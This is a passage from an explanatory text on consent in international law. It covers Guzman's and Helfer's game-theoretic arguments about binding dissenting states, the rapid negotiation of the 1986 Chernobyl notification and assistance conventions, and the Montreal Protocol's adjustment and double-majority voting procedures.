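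A problem arises when an agreement would benefit states overall but make one of them worse off. Guzman imagines a country whose factories pollute its neighbour. Suppose filters would cost the polluting country 10, and the cleaner air would be worth 2 to it and 15 to its neighbour. Together the two countries would gain 7, but the polluter would lose 8, so it refuses.

In economics, a change is a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. It is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement if the winners gain more than the losers lose, whether or not anyone compensates the losers. The filters are a Kaldor-Hicks improvement but not a Pareto improvement. Requiring every state to agree limits international law to Pareto improvements, and Guzman calls this the consent problem.

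The states that gain could pay the one that refuses, as in the earlier example of the ten polluting states. In principle, suitable payments can turn every Kaldor-Hicks improvement into a Pareto improvement, and states do make such bargains. Developing countries had long resisted stronger international protection for patents and copyrights, but accepted it in the talks that created the World Trade Organization, where rich countries could offer better access to their markets in return. Guzman admits that, on a less flattering account, developing countries had to accept the package or lose their place in the trading system.

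He thinks these bargains become much harder as the number of states grows. Twenty-three states negotiated the original postwar trade agreement, and the World Trade Organization had 153 members when he wrote. That raised the number of pairs of states that might need to make a deal from 253 to 11,628. The Doha Round of trade talks had begun in 2001 and showed no sign of ending in agreement. The European Union had the same difficulty after it admitted new members, and its Lisbon Treaty of 2009 let ministers decide more questions by qualified majority.

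Guzman also answers the worry that states will ignore rules they did not accept. He says high compliance is easy to get if the rules require no change in behavior, as with a law requiring people to breathe. Soldiers commit war crimes in almost every major war, but the ban is worth having if it reduces the number. On legitimacy, he says most people would think it undemocratic to require unanimity for national laws, since any small group could then block them.

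He shows that requiring consent blocks good rules, but not that voting would produce them. A vote counts states regardless of how much each has at stake, so in the earlier example ninety states could impose a costly chemical ban on the other ten. Voting can also block a good rule. If forty states would each gain 10 from a rule and sixty would each lose 1, the rule would fail despite a net gain of 340. Paying the losers reduces this problem, as do separate majorities for different groups of states when the groups match the interests at stake.

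Guzman accepts that relaxing the consent requirement would let some harmful rules through. He replies, fairly, that nobody has reason to think the present balance is right, but that doesn't establish how far to move. He would move only a little. He says that proposals for majority rule among states "smack of the utopian" and takes no position on whether global democracy would be desirable. He recommends that international organisations issue bolder non-binding guidance and that others press reluctant states to follow it. His criticism of vetoes is strong, but he gives much weaker support for binding votes.

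### Fewer outsiders, perhaps more violators

Helfer traces the effects of letting treaty members bind one another without individual consent. A government that expects others to impose new duties on it has one more reason to stay out. Negotiators must overcome that reluctance, whether by increasing the benefits of membership, lowering the standards, weakening the monitoring or restricting members' power to bind one another. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, smaller states worried about giving the UN Security Council power to make law, but they valued membership so much that they joined in return for minor concessions. Helfer thinks the prospect of later binding changes helps explain why environmental treaties often begin with modest commitments, though he adds that other causes also contributed.

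After joining, a state that objects to a new rule can try to renegotiate it, use an escape clause or leave. Helfer expects these options to fail more often than not. Few others may share the state's objection, the escape clause may not cover the rule, and leaving may do the state too much harm. A government determined to avoid the rule is therefore most likely to break it. He cites the economist Scott Barrett on the former Soviet countries that could not meet their ozone commitments in the early 1990s. Leaving the Montreal Protocol would have made them worse off and the other parties would not renegotiate, but the treaty specified no penalty for falling short.

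Violations are also harder to detect than failures to join, because a treaty's list of parties is public but a member can exceed its limit secretly. A binding vote could therefore make every state a party without reducing pollution.

Whether this happens depends largely on what Helfer calls the problem structure, which includes how many states are involved, what they know and what each gains or loses by cooperating. He compares problems using standard games from game theory. The payoffs in the tables below are invented.

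### When each state will comply if the others do

The stag hunt is named after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all work together, but each can catch a hare alone. A stag is a better meal, so everyone prefers to hunt it as long as all the others do too. Helfer, drawing on the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, applies the game to terrorist funding, because a single country that lets the money through can undermine every other country's controls.

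Suppose financial controls cost each of two states, A and B, 2 to adopt, and each state gains 5 only if both adopt them. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B complies | B does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | −2, 0 |
| **A does not comply** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

If A expects B to comply, A does best by complying too, because it gets 3 instead of 0. If A expects B not to comply, the controls would waste A's money. Two states that both want the top left cell can therefore stay stuck in the bottom right one.

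A will take the risk if it thinks B is more than 40 percent likely to comply, because it gives up 2 for a chance to receive 5. The required confidence rises quickly with the number of states. If ten states must all comply and each decides independently, A has to be about 90 percent sure of each of the other nine. With all 191 states that then belonged to the United Nations, it would have to be about 99.5 percent sure of each of the others.

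Ratification cannot easily provide that much confidence, because each state acts in its own time. A rule that binds every state on the same day can provide it if governments believe the others will carry out the rule. Each state then has its own reason to comply and needs no threat of punishment. In Helfer's view, the Security Council achieved this in 2001 when it ordered every UN member to freeze terrorist funds.

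But no state in this game has much reason to vote against the rule. A state that gains 3 if others comply, and loses nothing if they don't, should welcome a vote that makes their compliance more likely. The stag hunt is therefore a good argument for binding states that are slow, distracted or unsure of one another, but it hardly applies to a state that opposes the rule because it expects to lose from it.

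A small change in the payoffs also turns the stag hunt into a different game. If a state without controls earns 4 by attracting deposits that flee the other state, it does better by staying out even when the other complies, since joining would earn it only 3. Helfer acknowledges that terrorist attacks continued after 2001 and that this casts doubt on the stag hunt as a description of the problem.

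### When each state gains by breaking the rule

In a prisoners' dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. The earlier example of ten polluting states had this structure. With two states, suppose that each cut in pollution costs the state making the cut 4 and benefits both states by 3 each.

| | B cuts | B does not cut |
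|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A does not cut** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A and B each save 1 by not cutting, whatever the other does, so both end up with 0 when they could have had 2. A binding vote gives each state a legal duty to cut but does not change the numbers in the table. A state that would have stayed outside the treaty can now stay in it and cheat, which turns a participation deficit into a compliance deficit. Helfer puts climate change and the ozone layer in this category because the outcome depends on the sum of all countries' efforts, and each country is tempted to leave the effort to others.

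Suppose a state that breaks the rule loses something else worth 2. If B cuts, A now receives 1 by not cutting and 2 by cutting. If B does not cut, A receives −2 by not cutting and −1 by cutting. A does better by obeying in both cases. But this penalty works only if the other states detect more than half of violations. If they detect 40 percent, the expected loss is 0.8, which is less than the 1 that A saves by not cutting.

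Helfer describes three sources of such incentives. One is what economists call club goods, benefits that members can withhold from non-members. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty. It also offers developing members money and technology, which the other parties can suspend. When Mauritania failed to comply, the other parties took away its status as a developing country under the treaty and the benefits that came with it.

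Powerful states can also apply pressure from outside. The European Union offered lower tariffs to poor countries that ratified and carried out twenty-seven agreements on human rights, the environment and governance, but it gave little attention to what those countries did after ratifying. Checking a country's labour inspections or prisons takes far more work than checking that it has ratified an agreement.

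The last source, repeated contact, is the hardest of the three to measure. Officials who meet year after year may come to care about the common goal, or at least about how their colleagues see them. Helfer notes that scholars still dispute how well repeated contact works in human rights and have studied it mainly for duties that states already had.

Such incentives also make the case for outvoting a state less obvious. If a state would lose 2 by staying outside the treaty and only 1 by cutting, it has reason to join and accept the limit voluntarily. A binding vote then saves time and stops the state from holding out for better terms. Helfer makes a similar point about environmental treaties whose members come to see that a stricter limit benefits them all. Nonconsensual lawmaking then "does very little work," he writes, beyond speeding up a result they would have reached anyway.

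Speed may matter a good deal for rules that go out of date quickly. In the chemical cap example, the binding vote took effect two years and nine months before the ordinary amendment. The view faces a harder test when new evidence shows that a stricter limit would benefit some members and harm others. The members that gain can then use the procedure against those that lose, and the losers have the strongest reason to cheat. Helfer thinks that a binding rule can still succeed in such cases if the outside incentives are strong enough, but these incentives vary widely between treaties.

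### When everyone depends on the least secure state

For some problems, the result depends on the country that does least. Hijackers look for the airport with the poorest security, so extra guards elsewhere may protect nobody. Suppose five countries each pay 1 for every level of airport security and gain 2 for every level that all five have reached. If four are at level 8 and one is at level 3, each of the four pays 8 but gains only 6, and would save money by dropping to level 3.

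If the fifth country could improve at the same cost, five more levels would cost it 5 and bring it 10, so it would gain by improving. A rule requiring level 8 would then work much as in the stag hunt. But suppose the country is poor and each further level costs it 3. Reaching level 8 would then cost it 15 for a benefit of 10, so it would lose 5 by obeying.

The other four would gain 10 each if it improved, and could easily cover the 5. But a binding rule does not make them pay, and each would prefer that the other three did. Helfer points out that countries at low risk of attack are especially tempted to let others bear the expense. The committee that monitored the Security Council's 2001 order began offering technical help only after it found that some states could not comply. Its reports also helped to distinguish those states from others that were unwilling, which matters because money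 may solve the problem only for states that are unable to comply.

Helfer adds a milder version called the weaker link, in which extra effort by some states still does some good when others do too little. If most transferred luggage passes through one airport, careful screening there can partly make up for poor screening at others. Binding the last reluctant state is then less urgent, since the willing states can achieve something without it.

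### How far consent has declined

Legal writers have described a general move away from consent, but it has gone less far in some fields than in others. In environmental law, as Brunnée's classification showed, it mostly affects updates to existing commitments, and even there a state often keeps a veto. Helfer cites a study by Bernhard Boockmann and Paul Thurner of 400 environmental treaties and related texts, which found that treaties that let a majority adopt an amendment typically still require ratification. A state therefore gives up its veto over adoption but keeps one at ratification. When Helfer wrote, nobody had tested these procedures on fundamentally divided parties.

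In human rights, the pressure on consent comes from courts and expert committees. A state may ratify a treaty with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of one of its provisions. Some of these bodies have struck out reservations they considered invalid and held the state to the whole treaty. The United States, the United Kingdom and France formally objected when the UN Human Rights Committee claimed the power to do this. In the late 1990s, three Caribbean countries withdrew from human rights procedures after rulings that had in effect ended executions in the region. Helfer's games do little to justify binding dissenters here. A government generally gains little when another government treats its own citizens better, so the promise that others will comply is a weak reason to accept a ruling.

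Guzman finds that the exceptions to consent are too narrow to solve the problem he describes. The International Court of Justice, for example, can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction in some form. When he wrote, only a minority of UN members had accepted its jurisdiction in general, and the United Kingdom was the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. The Court had delivered 104 judgments in disputes between states since its founding.

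States also come under pressure from bodies that make no formal law. The Group of Seven industrialised countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering. It compares national laws with its own recommendations and blacklists countries that fall short. Banks and rating agencies react quickly, and Helfer reports that blacklisted countries have rewritten their financial laws to get off the list. Nico Krisch, an international lawyer, compared several fields in *The Decay of Consent* (2014) and found much of the movement away from consent in informal and hierarchical arrangements.

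This gives defenders of binding votes a better argument than a simple comparison with consent. A small country that avoids being outvoted in a treaty may instead face a blacklist based on standards it had no part in writing, whereas under the treaty it would have had a vote. The country could reply that it may lawfully ignore a recommendation, while an outvoted party that refuses to comply breaks the law. But that freedom is less useful to a country whose banks cannot do business until it complies.

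The fall in new treaties since 2000 fits this picture but does not prove it. The count by Pauwelyn and his colleagues covers only new treaties that reached the UN Secretary-General, so it leaves out a blacklist, or a limit that parties tightened under an old treaty. Governments may have moved their rule-making elsewhere, or they may have agreed on fewer rules of any kind.

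## What made the Chernobyl conventions of 1986 fast

After Chernobyl, governments made two treaties in five months. They left each state free to join or stay out, which avoided the dispute among the three views about rules that bind a state against its will. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a country to warn others of an accident that could spread radiation across its borders. The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency sets the terms on which countries help one another afterwards. Governments negotiated both at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and publishes safety standards.

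### From the accident to binding law

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after monitors in Sweden had detected the radiation. Australia began pressing for new agreements in early May. The dates below come from Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* (1987) and the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), a report from its Board of Governors to its General Conference. All IAEA member states attend the General Conference, and a smaller group of them forms the Board, which directs the agency's work.

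| Date | Step | Days after the accident |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 1986 | The Board decides to convene government experts | 25 |
| 21 July 1986 | Experts from 62 states begin work in Vienna | 86 |
| 15 August 1986 | The experts adopt both drafts by consensus | 111 |
| 26 September 1986 | The General Conference adopts both conventions and opens them for signature | 153 |
| 27 October 1986 | The notification convention enters into force | 184 |
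| 26 February 1987 | The assistance convention enters into force | 306 |

The experts negotiated for less than four weeks. Their talks began two months after the Board's decision and ended six weeks before the General Conference.

Adoption did not oblige any country to warn its neighbours. According to the IAEA circular *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), three states consented to be bound on the day the notification convention opened for signature, and it took effect a month later. Each state that consented after it took effect became bound thirty days after its own consent. Despite its early efforts, Australia, which signed on the first day, did not ratify until September 1987. The entry for the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* in the Dutch government's treaty database shows that the convention has bound Australia only since 23 October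 1987, nearly a year after it entered into force. Afghanistan also signed on the first day, and the database records no ratification.

### Work done before the accident

The experts had a good deal of earlier work to draft from. Watanabe traces it back to 1959, when the IAEA made a plan for arranging help after radiation accidents. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden signed a mutual assistance agreement with the Agency in 1963. A draft treaty on emergency assistance for a wider group of countries failed in the 1960s (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period*, 2006). In 1967, the IAEA instead circulated model agreements that neighbouring countries could adapt, and from 1977 several European countries concluded such agreements with one another.

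The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in the United States revived interest in a general treaty. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States asked the IAEA to convene a group to prepare one. The IAEA's members expected the negotiation to take time, so they chose to write advisory guidelines first, which could later serve as the basis for a treaty. The IAEA issued guidelines on mutual assistance in 1984 (INFCIRC/310) and on reporting accidents and exchanging information in 1985 (INFCIRC/321).

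When the experts met in July 1986, they worked from drafts by the IAEA's staff, which the Australian expert called invaluable. Austria's expert spoke of the political will it had taken to turn the guidelines into draft conventions. Five months understates how long such a treaty takes from scratch, because work on the guidelines had taken up part of the seven years since Three Mile Island.

But the guidelines would probably not have become treaties so soon without another accident. The American expert recalled that his government had made a proposal in 1981, and said that other countries had not been ready for such conventions until the previous few months. The same organisation considered the subject in both years, but by 1986 the public also wanted to see results from governments.

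### An existing forum and easy terms for joining

The IAEA saved governments from having to set up a conference, because its Board could assign the task, its staff could supply drafts, and its General Conference could adopt the result at a special session. The chairman of the experts' meeting, the Dutch ambassador L.H.J.B. van Gorkom, and the vice-chairmen from Egypt, Brazil and East Germany already represented their countries in Vienna.

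But a standing organisation does not guarantee speed. States adopted another IAEA convention, on protecting nuclear material from theft, in 1979, and it did not enter into force until February 1987, the same month as the assistance convention.

The final clauses of the 1986 conventions made a similar delay unlikely. Each convention needed only three consents to enter into force, and a government could consent by signature alone. Governments could also apply either convention provisionally while they completed their formalities, as the chairman hoped they would. Entry into force still depended on three states being willing, and the assistance convention received its third consent about four months after the notification convention did.

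Argentina's expert objected to these terms. A signature counted as full consent unless the government said otherwise, so he warned that silence alone could create rights and obligations. He also thought the small number of consents required was a worrying sign of the interests behind the conventions. His first objection is not very strong, because silence had an effect only if a government signed, and it could sign subject to ratification, as Australia did. Argentina did not sign the notification convention but joined it in 1990.

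Governments could also exempt themselves from some of the disputed provisions. A state joining either convention may declare that it does not accept compulsory arbitration or the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Under the assistance convention, it may also reject the articles on immunity for foreign helpers and on compensation claims. France announced during the talks that it might use these options. Malaysia's expert had objected to the immunities, which his country's own laws would normally govern, but noted that his government could decline them.

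The conventions were also cheap. Brazil's expert was pleased that neither had financial implications, and Belgium and the United States said that the IAEA should not need more money to carry them out. A promise to report accidents costs a government very little until it has one, whereas the pollution cuts in the earlier examples cost money every year. The Chernobyl conventions are therefore a weak precedent for treaties that require expensive changes at home.

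### What a state has to report

Article numbers here follow the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). Under Article 1, a state must report an accident if it releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State." The article covers reactors wherever they are, plants that make or reprocess nuclear fuel, waste facilities, and the transport and storage of fuel and waste. It also covers radioactive materials used in medicine, industry, farming and research, and those that power spacecraft. The Austrian lawyer B. Moser points out that it applies to both civil and military uses, in a 1989 article reprinted by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA.

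Under Article 2, the state responsible must "forthwith" tell the IAEA, and every state that the accident affects or may affect, what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It must then promptly send them any information it has that could help limit the harm. It can contact the states directly or through the IAEA. Article 4 requires the IAEA to pass the first warning on to all parties to the convention, all IAEA members and any other state that may be affected.

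Article 5 lists the details the state must send, including the cause of the accident and how it may develop, the quantity and composition of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and any protective measures outside the plant. The state has to provide only the data it has at the time, but must add to them as the emergency develops. Recipients may use the information freely unless the state supplied it in confidence.

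Argentina's expert found a gap in these articles. Article 4 requires the IAEA to supply further details after the first warning, on request, to parties and to its own members, but does not mention an affected country that is neither. Such a country could still receive the details from the state where the accident happened, because Article 2 covers all affected states, but it could not demand them from the IAEA. He also regretted that the experts had dropped an article requiring affected countries to report their own radiation measurements. Those reports would have helped countries further downwind follow the release.

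### A threshold that nobody defined

The convention does not define "radiological safety significance". The Dutch expert pointed out that, at least at first, the state where the accident happened therefore had to decide how much radiation was significant and how likely it was to reach another country.

Suppose a plant leaks and its government expects a dose of 3 units across the border if the wind blows that way. The government considers anything below 5 harmless, but its neighbour tells people to stay indoors at 2. The first government can decide in good faith that it has nothing to report, and the neighbour may learn of the leak from its own instruments. Such a disagreement was realistic. Switzerland's expert told the meeting that European countries had interpreted the international radiation limits very differently after Chernobyl.

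Austria, Italy and Switzerland had proposed a simpler test, under which a state would also have to notify others whenever a release led it to take emergency measures for its own population. The test was simpler because a government knows when it has ordered an evacuation, while finding out where the wind will carry a release may take hours. Some experts replied that the proposal went beyond the Board's instructions, which covered accidents with possible effects across borders. The Italian expert rejected that argument and reserved his government's position until the General Conference. The Dutch expert accepted the final text because he interpreted it as covering accidents that triggered a large emergency response at home, although the article does not say so explicitly.

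Canada and Portugal also wanted a clearer threshold. In his summing-up, the chairman called common terminology and measurements "a matter of high priority" and left them for later work.

The duty to notify is also limited to releases that could be significant for another state. Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain had proposed covering releases that could be significant in areas outside any state's control, which would include the high seas. The difference is relevant to the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, when the wind carried much of the radioactive material out over the Pacific. Japan had to notify only if the release could be significant for another country, whereas under the rejected proposal a significant release over the open ocean could have been enough.

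### Accidents with nuclear weapons

The hardest question was whether to include nuclear weapons. The proposal from Argentina and its six partners would have covered any nuclear accident with significant effects abroad, whatever its source. Iran submitted a version that named weapons and weapons tests. The American expert answered that accidents with weapons posed too small a hazard to justify detailed duties, and that his government had national security reasons for leaving them out. India's expert replied that if such accidents were so unlikely, the nuclear powers would have almost nothing to report. He added that other countries wanted only a warning and did not want to breach anyone's security.

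Until the day before the talks ended, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons activities, even an implicit one. On the last day, the chairman presented a compromise that became Article 3, under which states "may notify" others of accidents that Article 1 does not cover. China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States indicated that they would voluntarily report accidents with weapons. France had wanted the convention to cover every accident but maintained that a state could withhold information that might endanger its national security.

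Article 3 has little legal effect, since states can send warnings without a treaty, but its political effect was much larger. Iran's expert had said he would block the consensus, and Spain's had repeatedly said that his government would not join the convention unless the others accepted its proposals. Both went along with the compromise, and the Spanish expert cited the nuclear powers' statements as his reason. Japan's expert hoped that states would treat the new article as a legal obligation, although nothing in its wording supports that reading.

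Because the text needed consensus, any delegation could block it, but doing so in the summer of 1986 would have been embarrassing. The American expert said it would be irresponsible not to compromise when national leaders and the public were waiting for the conventions. Under the deadline, the United States had to accept some mention of other accidents, and the supporters of full coverage had to accept voluntary coverage. India's expert said the drafts had "congenital defects" but did not obstruct the agreement.

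### Who pays

Neither convention requires the country where an accident began to compensate its neighbours. The assistance convention does assign the costs and risks of helping. A country that asks for help must reimburse the country that provides it, unless the help was offered free of charge. Unless it has opted out, the country receiving help must also pay for injuries to the helpers and damage to their equipment, and deal with claims that others bring against the helpers. These further duties do not apply if the individuals who caused the harm committed wilful misconduct.

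Luxembourg had no nuclear plants but was next to a very large one. Its expert objected strongly that a country whose accident contaminated another could send a team to clean up and then charge the contaminated country for the work. He wanted whoever caused the contamination to bear the costs, and thought his government very unlikely to sign. By August 1987, Watanabe's list of states that had signed or ratified the notification convention included Luxembourg, but the list for the assistance convention did not.

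The rule has a practical purpose. A government may hesitate to send doctors and engineers into a contaminated area if somebody can sue them there, and the American expert said that accepting these provisions would make it easier for his country to help. This is a reason to protect the helpers from lawsuits, but it does not explain why a country that caused the accident should be able to charge for its help.

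Governments were in no hurry to settle liability between states. In March 1987, an IAEA committee decided to work first on a protocol linking two existing treaties on the liability of plant operators and treated a global convention on the liability of states as a longer-term possibility. States concluded the protocol in 1988.

### Use and updating since 1986

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA describe the practical arrangements that developed for some later events outside the strict scope of the conventions. The IAEA's emergency centre operates around the clock and helps coordinate the response to radiation emergencies, whatever their cause. Since 1989, an IAEA manual has explained how governments should send warnings and request help, and its 2004 edition took account of both deliberate attacks and accidents. National authorities began meeting every two years in 2001. In May 2005,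 the IAEA tested the system with a simulated accident at Romania's Cernavoda plant.

A new manual can improve how countries communicate, but it cannot create a duty to report accidents with weapons. That would take an amendment adopted by two-thirds of the parties, or 88 of 132 states. The amendment would enter into force after three states consented, but a nuclear power could stay under the old text by not accepting it. The 1986 conventions were therefore made quickly but offer no quick way to change every party's duties.

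The convention is also unclear about who must report an accident at an occupied plant. Under Article 1, a state must report accidents at its own facilities and at those of people or companies "under its jurisdiction or control." Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in March 2022, so Ukraine has legal jurisdiction over the site while Russia has physical control. Both are parties to the convention. The clause could require both to report an accident there, or let each claim that the duty belonged to the other. The American expert praised the text in 1986 for avoiding vague or multiple responsibilities, but he was speaking of ordinary accidents, for which the responsible state is usually obvious.

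It is also unclear whether damage from a military attack counts as an accident. Australia's expert said in 1986 that "accident" included sabotage and terrorist attacks. Moser thought that a "radiological emergency" under the assistance convention could include war damage, but he wanted an amendment to settle the point. Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a later treaty on power plants, have referred to both 1986 conventions when discussing the war. Some said they were reviewing or updating their own emergency plans, according to the yearbook article *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*.

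### What haste cost

Few countries seem to have stayed away because the conventions were made quickly. By August 1987, less than a year after the conventions opened, 68 states had signed or ratified the notification convention and 66 the assistance convention. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* now lists 132 states and four international organisations as parties to the notification convention, including 31 countries with a working nuclear power plant. The assistance convention had 128 parties in November 2023, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*.

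However, many of these countries took years to join. Algeria signed the notification convention in 1987 and ratified it in 2004, and Kyrgyzstan became a party only in October 2025. North Korea, which has since built nuclear weapons, took part in the 1986 talks and signed the convention but is not on the list of parties. The low threshold let willing states start early but did not speed up ratification by the others.

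The fast pace of the talks did hurt the text, though it had little to do with some of the weaknesses. Moser attributes the omission of weapons to the nuclear powers' unwillingness to accept international rules for their military sector, and a few more months would hardly have changed that. The undefined threshold is easier to blame on the timetable, because several governments asked for a definition and radiation experts could have worked on one. But some governments might have resisted a precise threshold anyway, because it would have reduced their discretion. The gap in Article 4 looks like a drafting fault that another round of talks could have fixed.

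States took much longer to negotiate the Convention on Nuclear Safety, although they did so at the same organisation and partly in response to the same accident. They adopted it in June 1994, after two years of preparatory work, and it entered into force in October 1996. It requires more of governments, which must regulate their power plants and submit reports for other parties to review. But it applies only to civil power plants on land, while the notification convention also covers military reactors. With more time in 1986, states might have defined a significant release better, but they would probably still have left nuclear weapons out of the notification convention.

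## How the Montreal Protocol changes its limits without ratification

Under the Chernobyl conventions, a party's duties change only if it accepts an amendment. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 to limit the production and consumption of ozone-destroying chemicals. It has the same slow amendment procedure, but it also has a faster one, called adjustment.

Governments had good reason to expect to revise the first limits. The chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, but scientists did not report the hole over Antarctica until 1985. Substitutes were then unavailable, too costly or thought unfeasible, and some of the main industries opposed any controls, according to Birmpili (2018), who headed the treaty's secretariat when she wrote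 *Montreal Protocol at 30*.

The first limits were mild. The 1987 text of *Article 2*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), required parties to hold their consumption of CFCs (production plus imports minus exports) at the 1986 level, then cut it to 20 percent below that level from July 1993 and to half that level from July 1998. Parties only had to stop increasing their consumption of halons, which are used to put out fires.

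### From proposal to binding limit

Paragraph 9 of the current text, UNEP's *Article 2*, sets out the steps for an adjustment. The parties must base an adjustment on assessments of the science, the environmental effects, the available technology and its cost, which expert panels prepare at least every four years. The panels do not have to recommend the new limit, so governments can still disagree about which limit the evidence supports.

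The parties can change the size and timing of the limits. They can also change the figures that weight each chemical by its power to destroy ozone or warm the climate. The treaty caps a party's weighted total for a group of chemicals, so if one chemical's figure goes up, a party that relies on it may have to use less.

The secretariat must send a proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus and may vote only "as a last resort", once those efforts are exhausted. Article 2(9) does not define when efforts are exhausted, so a reluctant government can always ask for more talks. If the parties vote, the proposal needs the support of two-thirds of those present and voting, including a majority in each of two groups of countries.

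The depositary then notifies every party. The decision binds them all, including any that voted against it, but each country's constitution determines whether its courts must apply it. The decision takes effect six months after the notice unless the parties have set another date.

The time the depositary takes to send the notice adds to the delay. According to the United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995), the parties adopted changes in Vienna on 7 December 1995. The Secretary-General sent the notice on 5 February 1996, and most of the changes took effect on 5 August. The parties had chosen 1 January 1997 for a change to the annex on methyl bromide, a pesticide. The main changes took about fourteen months to go from proposal to binding rule, including the six months' warning before the meeting.

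The Protocol allows a limit to be lowered to zero, unlike the treaty in the earlier example, which kept its limit between 5 and 10 tonnes. A government that ratified in 1988 therefore accepted a 50 percent cut in CFCs and a procedure that could turn that cut into a ban. It could still identify the worst case, a ban on the five CFCs and three halons then on the list, but it could not know how soon this would happen.

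### The double majority

In 1987, the two-thirds majority needed to change the limits had to include parties responsible for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals, which protected the biggest users. Weakening the treaty was harder than strengthening it, because the parties could cancel the planned 50 percent cut only if two-thirds of them voted to do so and those voting in favor accounted for two-thirds of CFC consumption.

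The parties replaced the consumption test at their London meeting in June 1990. Under the amendment they adopted there, UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), the two-thirds majority must include both a majority of the "Article 5" parties present and voting and a majority of the others. An Article 5 party is a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the CFCs and halons the protocol first listed. It may comply with the limits ten years later than other parties.

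Suppose 100 Article 5 parties and 45 others vote on a stricter limit.

| Group | In favour | Against | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parties | 115 | 30 | 97 | Reached |
| Article 5 parties | 95 | 5 | 51 | Reached |
| Other parties | 20 | 25 | 23 | Not reached |

The proposal has 79 percent of the votes but fails because it is three votes short in the second group. Any 23 of the 45 could block a change that the other 122 parties wanted. If the 45 included the 27 member states of the European Union, those states could block a change by themselves. Under the 1987 rule, the proposal would have passed if the 30 opponents accounted for 40 percent of consumption and failed if they accounted for 60 percent.

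With these numbers, requiring a separate majority of Article 5 parties makes no difference. Even if all 45 other parties vote in favour, the proposal needs votes from 52 Article 5 parties, more than half of them, to reach 97.

The double-majority requirement did matter in 1990. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) lists 54 parties in London, about 24 of them developing countries. The other 30 would have needed only six developing countries to reach two-thirds. As more developing countries joined, the requirement came to protect mainly the industrialised minority.

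In 1990, the parties also wanted more developing countries to join. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who led UNEP, told the meeting that the existing parties accounted for over 90 percent of production and consumption of ozone-destroying chemicals. A hundred UN members had not joined, and two of them had over a third of the world's population. A voting rule based on consumption would have given such countries little influence while their consumption was still low.

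### What still needs ratification

An adjustment can't add a new chemical to the Protocol's controls. Article 2(10) requires the parties to add chemicals through the amendment procedure of the 1985 ozone convention, the Protocol's parent treaty, and those amendments need ratification.

The London meeting used both procedures. The parties agreed by adjustment to halve CFCs by 1995, cut them by 85 percent by 1997 and end them by 2000. They also agreed by adjustment to end halons by 2000, except for essential uses. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), a text in an American treaty collection, dates these changes to 29 June 1990 and their entry into force to 7 March 1991. The changes bound every party 251 days after they were agreed.

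The same meeting adopted the London Amendment, which added more CFCs and two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, created a fund for developing countries, and changed the voting rule. The amendment entered into force 773 days later, on 10 August 1992, and only for the states that had ratified it. UNEP lists decisions about ratifying the amendments from each of the next few annual meetings.

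The seventeen months between the two dates made little practical difference, because the London Amendment's first limits applied only from 1 January 1993, almost five months after it entered into force, to give industry time to change over. The faster procedure mattered more at the Copenhagen meeting in November 1992, when the parties moved the end of halons forward from 2000 to 1 January 1994. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that the Copenhagen adjustments bound all parties from 22 September 1993. An amendment that took as long as London's would have entered into force in early January 1995, a year after the ban was due to start.

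Once an amendment has put a chemical on the list, the parties can tighten its limits by adjustment. They did this in Copenhagen, only three months after the London Amendment took effect, moving the phase-out date for carbon tetrachloride from 2000 to 1996 and for methyl chloroform from 2005 to 1996. A party that had not ratified the amendment had no limits on these chemicals to tighten, so the new dates presumably did not bind it either. But for each chemical, the London Amendment treated a state that had not accepted the limits as a non-party, and the parties had to ban trade with it in that chemical.

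The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 is a more recent example of the slower route. It covers 19 hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced earlier chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. According to Birmpili, the parties spent six years discussing HFCs and another year formally negotiating. They agreed to reduce HFCs by 80 to 85 percent by the late 2040s. Industrialised countries were to start in 2019, and most of the reduction in developing countries was to come much later.

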